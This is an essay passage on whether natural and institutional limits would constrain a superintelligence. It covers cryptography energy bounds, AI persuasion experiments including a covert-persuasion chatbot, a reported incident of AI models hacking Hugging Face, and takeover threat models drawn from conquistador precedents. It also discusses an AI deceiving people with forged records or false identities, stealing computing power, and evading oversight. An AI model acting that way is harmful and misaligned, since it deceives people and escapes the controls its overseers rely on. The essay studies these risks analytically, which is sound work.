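The results are better evidence of how much room there was for discovery, which even experts had underestimated. According to Zador, Tao said in October that AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. Nobody knows how much room for discovery remains. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model behind OpenAI's October release had worked on about 4,000 problems and made progress on fewer than one in ten.

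In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Mathematics can't be solved in the strict sense, because Gödel showed that no fixed set of axioms settles every mathematical question. AI could still become better than people at answering every question they care about.

### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its problems are stated exactly and a program such as Lean can check each attempt without human help. An AI can therefore fail thousands of times and keep only the attempt that works. Most sciences depend on slower tests, and historians cannot rerun the Roman Empire to find out why it fell. Success in mathematics is more likely to carry over to work such as programming and chip design, where tests are quick, although a test may still miss what people wanted.

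Proving a famous theorem may also change little outside mathematics. Days before OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem (whether the equations of fluid flow can break down), Tao (2026) wrote that an answer would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Scientists already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do.

It also matters more whether people understand an answer when nothing like Lean can check it. They can rely on the Riemann proof before they understand it because computers have checked every step. If an AI recommended an economic policy for reasons that nobody could follow, people would have to trust it or wait for the results. A readable explanation would help only if it gave the AI's real reasons. Even in mathematics, people can end up studying a different argument from the one a computer checked. Torres describes a paper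 by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the Lean proof.

McGinn's question about consciousness would be even harder. If a superintelligence offered an explanation that made no sense to anyone, people would have no agreed test of whether the explanation was wrong or they were unable to understand it.

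## Whether human-made systems are exempt from natural limits

Limits on energy, computation, prediction and understanding apply to a superintelligence whatever it is working on. Newcomers who accept this may still make an exception for human-made systems. Some think natural limits do not apply inside a market or computer network, but they misunderstand what "nature" means. Others expect a superintelligence to get past any lock or rule people can devise. Whether it could depends on what the lock or rule relies on.

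### Two senses of "nature"

In his essay *Nature* (1874), John Stuart Mill distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the wider sense, nature is everything that happens, together with the powers that make it happen. In the narrower sense, it is only what happens without people intending it. A canal, for example, is natural only in the wider sense.

Mill calls the wider sense of "nature" the scientific one, and it includes everything artificial. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree that the wind has blown into the water. The builder of a steam engine adds no new power to the world, but arranges fire, water and metal so that the steam can push on something. Mill thinks all people ever do to matter is move it into place, after which its own properties produce the result. The muscles that move it and the intelligence that plans the move are powers of nature too.

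Stock markets are made of human rules and numbers, but they also depend on physics. In 2010 a company opened a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cost about $300 million and followed a straighter route than older cables. It cut about three milliseconds from the round trip, and traders paid heavily to use it. Some soon switched to microwave towers, because signals travel about a third more slowly through glass than through air. A superintelligent trader might make far more money than these firms, but it could not react in New Jersey to a price in Chicago before light could carry the news. Software has limits too, since the halting problem restricts what programs can compute.

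Mill also explains how people can seem to escape nature. They cannot suspend a law, but they can use one law to counteract another, or move out of the circumstances where a law matters. An aeroplane's wings push air downwards hard enough to offset the plane's weight, while gravity continues to act. A superintelligence could presumably find many more methods like this. Mill's argument gives reason to expect that everything it did would use natural laws, but not that it would be weak.

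### Why the exception is tempting

People can change their rules and designs, but they can't change natural laws such as gravity. For example, a parliament can double a speed limit, but a car going twice as fast will still need about four times the distance to brake.

Many everyday obstacles are like the speed limit. A slow approval process or a badly written program stays in the way only because nobody has improved it, and a superintelligence might improve it quickly. But no designer, however clever, could remove every obstacle inside a human-made system. A delivery company with perfect software, warehouses and contracts would still need energy to carry a parcel up a hill.

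The philosopher John Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. That the bill is a piece of paper is a brute fact, and that it is money is an institutional fact. Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, gives the rules behind institutional facts the general form "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money in the United States. Smith (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, illustrates the distinction between brute and institutional facts with the planet Earth, which does not need human institutions to exist, and Utah, which does.

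People can therefore end an institutional fact by ceasing to accept it, as when a country withdraws its old banknotes. But institutions are still subject to natural limits. The London Review of Books' *The Construction of Social Reality* quotes Searle as saying that "there are no institutional facts without brute facts". Money needs paper, or magnetic traces on a disk, and a fire can destroy a bank's only ledger regardless of banking law.

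Searle's theory also bears on whether rules would restrain a superintelligence. He holds that institutions create duties, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. But he admits that many people recognise their duties and are unmoved by them, and the same could be true of an AI that knew every statute.

In a 2015 article, Searle replies to Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who explain institutions partly as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them. The standard example is driving on the right. Searle objects that this account leaves out duty, since he must keep his promises even if most people break theirs. He may be right about human institutions, but the equilibrium account better describes an AI that felt no duties. Such an AI would have a reason to respect property as long as banks, courts and police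 could block or punish theft, and would lose that reason once it could evade them.

A superintelligence could not become the owner of a mine or the president of a country on its own, because ownership and political office exist only while people accept them. It would have to win people over, deceive them or do without their acceptance. Deception might be enough for a while, since a forged entry in a land registry works as well as a genuine one until somebody notices.

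### What a long key protects

Codes are a useful test of what human-made systems can withstand, because part of their strength comes from physics. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits. Someone without the key can still read the message by trying every possible key, given enough time and energy.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a computer merely counts through them, without testing any, and erases one bit for each. By Landauer's bound, erasing a bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the count takes at least

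2¹²⁸ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 10¹⁸ J

This is about 270 terawatt-hours, a little more than half of what the world's data centres used in 2025, so the bound alone doesn't put a 128-bit key out of reach. But today's computers use roughly a billion times the minimum energy, so the count would use about nine million years of the world's electricity. Testing every key at 10¹⁸ keys a second would also take 11 trillion years.

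A 256-bit key is only twice as long as a 128-bit key, but it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Counting through them would take at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives off about 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would need the Sun's entire output for more than 10²² years. Cooling the computer to 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy only a hundredfold.

There are two ways around this calculation. A reversible computer could in principle count without erasing anything, so the energy bound would not apply to it. A quantum computer could use a search method that Lov Grover discovered in 1996, which needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. For a 256-bit key, that is still around 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster.

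Exhaustive search thus favours the defender. Each extra bit adds almost no work for the user but doubles the work of an attacker with an ordinary computer. Greater intelligence would not change this as long as the attacker had to search.

### Attacks that skip the search

An attacker who finds a pattern in a cipher often doesn't have to search through all the possible keys. One of the oldest ciphers replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, for example every E with a Q. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, equivalent to a key of about 88 bits, yet people solve such ciphers as casual puzzles. They notice that one symbol appears more often than any other, guess that it stands for E, and work from there.

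Modern ciphers hide such patterns much better, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the ones in everyday use. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, relies on problems that seem hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Even a proof that P and NP are different would not show that these problems are hard.

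AI has begun to find shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that its researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, and the AES attack targeted a version with seven rounds of scrambling. The full 128-bit version has ten rounds. Neither attack affected any system in use.

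The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. Each company had made its discovery independently. According to the statement, the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

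They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the flaws break the algorithms or only weaken them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

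According to the joint statement, the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. These newer algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. But the assurance does not cover separate research that Anthropic had published days earlier, which describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. One of them is ML-KEM, which the US National Security Agency has announced no plans to abandon. The attack would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

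A cipher is a human-made system, but its designers don't decide how strong it is. They choose the algorithm, and mathematics determines whether there is a shortcut for breaking it. A superintelligence could find a shortcut that people had missed, but it could not create one where none existed.

People can respond by changing the design. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organisations to prepare to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding everything around it, because cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) likewise calls this agility, rather than faith in any single algorithm, the real measure of readiness. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old ones. He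 makes an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine every hard problem that public-key cryptography could rely on. Strangers could then no longer agree on a key online, and people would have to deliver keys in advance.

Replacement is slow, however. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their highest-priority systems. A new cipher also does not protect messages encrypted with the old one that somebody has already copied and can decode later.

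### Locks that intelligence cannot pick

The one-time pad cipher is provably unbreakable, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its key is random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never used again. For every message of the same length, some key would turn the scrambled text into that message, so an attacker can't tell from the text which message is the real one. A superintelligence could only guess the message from what it already knew about the sender.

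The one-time pad is mathematically sound, but it is vulnerable because people have to make, deliver and destroy the keys. During the Second World War, Soviet code makers broke a rule by issuing some key pages twice, which later let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages.

Hardware can fail as well. A computer's operating system stops one program from changing another's memory, but the memory is a grid of tiny electric charges. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in memory it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows. A year later, Google engineers used this effect to take control of a computer, exploiting a law of nature to get round the rules set by its software.

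Natural laws can also help people defend against an AI. A computer without power can't run a program, however intelligent, and a computer with no connection to the outside world can't send a message to a bank. These barriers work whether or not the AI follows rules, but people have to keep the computer disconnected and be willing to cut its power.

### Persuading people

An attacker that cannot break a cipher can try to persuade someone to hand over the key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI is unusually good at changing minds. It compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations, using four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments concerned British policy issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after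 a conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
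| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

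In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not they were accurate, and people were bad at noticing the inaccurate ones.

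If volume is the explanation, a superintelligence may have less room to improve at persuasion than the table suggests. Tripling the number of claims added about four points. If the next four points took another tripling, the AI would have to make more than 100 claims in a conversation, and few people would read them. But a superintelligence might find a better method than adding more facts.

The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

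These people had agreed to take part in the conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

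The researchers then treated one survey question as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the result by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, although a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small shift. The single open conversation moved the result by 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, so most of the covert arguments had no chance to persuade anyone. Participants expected to hear more of the arguments were no more persuaded than the rest. Although the covert chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, participants rated it as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

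Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Their conclusion seems right for a company that wants to nudge millions of customers without their noticing. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that needs help from one system administrator, because it could choose its target and hold a long, open conversation under a false identity. But handing over a key is a much bigger step than changing an opinion about policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus, and neither study tested anything like it.

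Institutions already guard against individuals being fooled. Many banks require two employees to approve a large transfer. If an attacker has a 10% chance of persuading any one person and the decisions are independent, it has a 1% chance of persuading two and a one-in-a-million chance of persuading six. The calculation fails if one trick works on everybody, such as a convincing forged order from the head of the bank. An AI would gain more from finding such a trick than from becoming slightly more persuasive.

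### The case that institutions will hold

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that institutions do constrain AI. They expect AI to be transformative over decades, as electricity was, and reject the picture of it as a separate species that people may lose control of.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that happen at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Adoption is usually the slowest, because it requires people to change how they work. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories to give each machine its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to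 be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and customers demand evidence of safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People can keep a capable system weak by limiting its access, monitoring it, and designing systems that fail safely. They expect more and more human work to consist of this sort of control.

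One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment has since partly tested this, and the result counts somewhat against it, since the AI got people to give up about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did. But the amounts were tiny, and people who enjoy giving to charity may not see a donation as against their interests.

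The main objection is that the argument about adoption applies only to AI that people choose to use. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI system, but an AI that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Slow adoption could not have protected Hugging Face, because the hack did not depend on the company adopting the models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

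In this situation, slow institutions can even be a weakness. The month after the hack, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital that takes a year to approve new software may take as long to replace software that an AI has learned to attack. Some signatories sell AI and security services, so they had a commercial interest in the warning, but the breaches that preceded it were real.

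Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the hack was a failure of the controls they recommend, and that OpenAI should have given its models less access. That is a fair defence of the controls, but it means that safety depends on companies using them properly, not on how slowly society changes.

How much institutions can restrain an AI acting on its own therefore depends on what it is trying to do. It could copy a file from a badly protected server without anyone's consent, but selling a new drug through pharmacies would require the cooperation of regulators, doctors and patients, any of whom could refuse. Many larger projects fall in between. An AI trying to run a million copies of itself might steal some computing power unnoticed, but the companies that own chips on that scale track their electricity bills and would probably notice a larger theft.

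## What the limits imply for catastrophic risk

Some people conclude from these limits that a superintelligence could never cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of a large share of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the world. Their argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence must obey the laws of nature.
2. Those laws put a ceiling on what it can do.
3. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to do something above that ceiling.
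4. So it cannot cause a catastrophe.

The people most worried about superintelligence accept that the laws of nature would bind it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections the book answers. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) also takes the danger seriously but doesn't expect a superintelligence to violate the laws of physics or solve the halting problem.

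The argument is weak because a catastrophe would not require abilities above the ceiling. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people without any intelligence directing it. Neither a nuclear war nor an engineered pathogen would break a law of physics. People wiped out the passenger pigeon because they had guns, nets and the telegraph, even though the same natural laws applied to both species. A superintelligence would likewise need only a large enough advantage over people, and it could have that advantage with abilities far below any natural ceiling.

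Someone could repair the argument by claiming that natural limits leave too little room for such an advantage. This claim is more serious, and it depends partly on how large the advantage has to be.

### Small forces that won and lost

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a modest advantage can be enough for a takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand European soldiers at a time, sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

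Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that better weapons explain all this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised on earlier conquests. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. An AI might win in a similar way, by advising one side in a human conflict and gradually becoming the real ruler.

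Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox was killing the Aztecs during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Withdrawing it seems hasty. Afonso's was the only one of the three conquests that happened without an epidemic, and it was less complete than Kokotajlo suggests, since Afonso failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea.

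The conquistadors had some bad failures, though Kokotajlo says they did not have many. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land for another three centuries. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 even though the United States had a far greater technical advantage over them than Cortés had over the Aztecs.

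The programmer Maciej Ceglowski adds a comic example in his 2016 Idle Words talk. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus that were ruining farmers' crops. The birds scattered, the army gave up, and Ceglowski says the emus won. But the government later found a better method. It paid bounties to local hunters, who killed more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934.

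These cases differ partly in how much the invaded society depended on a few people or places. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and gave orders through him, but the Mapuche had no emperor to capture. Today, millions of people may depend on one power grid, although no single government controls the world. An AI might therefore find it much easier to do enormous damage than to rule everyone.

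### Whether intelligence gives enough leverage

Sceptics can accept that superintelligence is possible and still doubt that it would bring overwhelming power. They think power depends mostly on resources, allies and physical access, so a mind far more intelligent than a human's might be only a little more powerful than a government. This is sometimes called the leverage objection.

Ceglowski gives two versions of this argument. In the first, Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have talked one into a cat carrier, and an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. This example is weak because people, unlike cats, understand arguments. In the second, better example, Intel's best chip designers are stranded on a desert island and would need centuries to make a microchip, because the necessary tools and knowledge are spread across a whole civilisation.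 But an AI would start with access to that civilisation and could order from its factories, as chip designers do.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a fuller version of this argument. In chess, both players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that already control money, land and armies. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes helped win a war, but none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries were useful only with a state's resources behind them.

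This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring political office. It is weaker evidence that intelligent people with few resources can't change the world. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the same bomb project, is a counterexample. He had no troops or political office, but he passed secrets to the Soviet Union and helped it test a bomb years before most American officials expected. The scientists were also mostly loyal to their governments, so we can't learn much from their story about what they could have done together if they had been disloyal.

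*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* mentions another person who was powerful despite severe constraints, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. But Guzmán already had money and an organisation outside, which an AI would first have to acquire.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) conclude in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", and they use chess to try to quantify the effect of unequal resources. They would have bet their life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. But they estimate that playing without a queen would lower its rating by about 2,000 points, from about 3,500 to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should win easily.

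The conclusion is right, but the calculation is rough, because how much a missing queen matters depends on how well the opponent exploits it. Programs trained for such handicaps have since beaten strong players in fast games while playing without a queen. An AI that could avoid open conflict until it had gathered resources would also not have to start at such a large disadvantage.

Understanding AI also makes an argument that does not depend on natural limits. People facing a dangerous AI could ask other AIs for help, just as a weak chess player can match a computer by copying another computer's moves. If several laboratories have similar systems, perhaps none will get far enough ahead to win. This could protect people, but only if the other systems are trustworthy. Copies of the same model would share its faults, and rival models trained in similar ways might share many of them.

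The usual case for danger also has a gap between intelligence and power. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which makes any superintelligence powerful by definition. If intelligence means performance on cognitive tasks, the link to power still has to be shown. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* on the book's website, that a strong advantage in only one or two areas may be enough to gain power, since groups of people have often dominated others through modest advantages in science, technology and planning. Their example is also the conquistadors, so the argument has the same strengths and weaknesses as Kokotajlo's.

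### Whether known physics still holds surprises

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a superintelligence's inventions would be less surprising than people imagine. The physics of energy is so well understood that anything it built would probably be something people had already considered, such as a fusion power station. AlphaZero taught itself chess from scratch and came to play many of the openings that people had used for centuries. A superintelligence asked to make more paperclips would presumably invest in good equipment and put factories near sources of metal and energy, much as a management consultant would advise.

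Nielsen reaches a different conclusion from the same physics. He thinks many discoveries are hidden in existing theories. The basic equation of quantum mechanics is a century old, but he says physicists still can't derive the ordinary flow of water from it. Public-key cryptography was also a new phenomenon hidden in familiar ideas about computation. The December 2026 joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI fits this pattern, since the weaknesses they found in widely used cryptography had been there all along.

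Some undiscovered possibilities may be dangerous. Nielsen asks readers to forget about AI and consider whether an all-knowing oracle could give a bright teenager a simple recipe for a device that would destroy the world, costing $10,000 and taking a month to build. He calls this a "recipe for ruin". His fictional example is ice-nine, from a Kurt Vonnegut novel. It is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans.

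One reply is that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because a fairly simple arrangement of molecules can be too unlikely to have occurred by chance anywhere on Earth. He also points to a real event about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria began to release large amounts of oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the life that existed then. The bacteria did not need intelligence to do this, only the ability to multiply.

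Nobody knows whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen says that scientists with a broad knowledge of technology often find the idea plausible, but their intuitions are not strong evidence. Even if one exists, a superintelligence might be unable to find it, and Nielsen accepts that the gap between superintelligence and complete knowledge could be vast. He explains that the question is hard to settle because if people could describe a route to disaster in full detail, following it would not require superhuman intelligence, and publishing it would be dangerous. This doesn't show that those who worry about such a route are right, but it means sceptics are asking them for something they can't responsibly provide.

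Known dangers such as pandemics show that small causes can kill millions of people, so the case for concern does not depend on exotic ways of causing harm.

### Which limits would slow a catastrophe

A limit reduces catastrophic risk only if a dangerous plan runs into it. The table compares how some limits would affect a catastrophe with how they would affect the benefits people hope for.

| Limit | Effect on a catastrophe | Effect on benefits |
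|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | Slows plans that need new technology; hardly affects attacks with existing tools | Slows new medicines and materials |
| Manufacturing takes time | Slows anything that needs many robots or machines; hardly affects software or things that copy themselves | Slows new housing, hospitals and power stations |
| Energy is scarce in the short term | Slows the growth of AI and industry; hardly affects an AI using existing data centres | Makes large-scale use of AI more expensive |
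| Chaos limits prediction | Blocks plans that need exact long-range forecasts; hardly affects plans that can change along the way | Prevents exact long-range weather forecasts |
| No signal travels faster than light | Almost none on Earth | Almost none on Earth |
| No method can check every program | May make it harder for people to detect a dangerous AI | Rules out a perfect test for safe software |

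Researchers disagree about how much the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fast-thinking AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but they expect it to shorten the wait by getting more from old data, running many tests at once, or building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. They cite the Human Genome Project, whose scientists improved their methods so much that they did most of the mapping in the last two years and finished two years early. The project still took 13 years, so the example shows only that better methods can shorten the wait.

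*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes the opposite view: an AI could never become a good general problem solver without slow, laborious experience of the real world. If so, a system could not become superintelligent overnight inside a data centre, and people would have some chance to notice it improving. But AI systems now work with millions of people at once, so they could gain experience much faster than any one person.

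The same limits can also slow defence more than attack. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that if AI can help design deadly viruses, it can also help design vaccines against them. That is true, but design is often the quick part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between, while the virus kept spreading on its own. Better preparation, such as keeping vaccine factories on standby, could shorten the delay.

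Most medical treatments must be safe and work reliably for many people, whereas an attack might need to succeed only once. Anyone who thinks natural limits would keep a superintelligence too weak to do serious harm should therefore also doubt that AI will cure most diseases within a decade.

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a terrible disaster. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it wouldn't be easy for AI to cause extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the RAND research found that AI could do so only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics are a more likely route than nuclear war or climate change.

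Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could wait. Slow factories and long experiments would then protect nobody. This reply is convincing about what could follow a loss of control, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control. An AI with power also wouldn't necessarily use it against people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales says that most discussion has tried to show that AI might seize power, and has neglected whether this would leave people disempowered.

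### Planning for an AI with limits

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), Michael Wulfsohn wrote that he had been preoccupied with a "god scenario", in which a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly and has complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below 50%, yet he paid little attention to the possibility that progress would be slow or that people would stay in control. He came to think it most likely that several world powers would get advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it, leaving the world with many of its existing problems.

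Wulfsohn was describing his own experience and had no evidence that the god scenario had led other people concerned about AI to make worse decisions, though it could have. Someone planning for an all-powerful machine would see no use in any precaution except giving it the right values before it is switched on. They may then neglect precautions that make sense against an AI that needs electricity, chips and human help, such as tracking large purchases of computing power, keeping backups offline and operating critical equipment without an internet connection. They may also neglect the risk of people misusing a weaker AI.

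The opposite mistake is to assume that any limit protects us, since a system could improve a great deal before reaching it. Kaplan comes close to this mistake when he argues that self-improvement can't accelerate forever, just as no web browser can load a page before somebody asks for it. In his example, a programmer cuts the loading time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second before reaching that limit.

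Limits that only cause delay are useful if the delay is long enough for people to prepare and they use it to do so. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were fairly sure that people had at least 20 years before the most serious risks became pressing. By multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps, they estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Since then, AI has become cheaper much faster than they expected hardware to improve, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That milestone is easier to reach because it requires neither cheap robots nor the automation of most jobs, so AI could reach it without proving the 2023 forecast wrong.

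Even if its assumptions are right, the 2023 forecast does not cover every kind of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which a superintelligence performs one extraordinary feat, such as designing a weapon that could kill everyone, because the cost of running the AI hardly matters if it has to succeed only once. Their estimate was for cheap AI labour on a vast scale. A shortage of chips and electricity could delay that for years and still leave enough of both for a single dangerous project.
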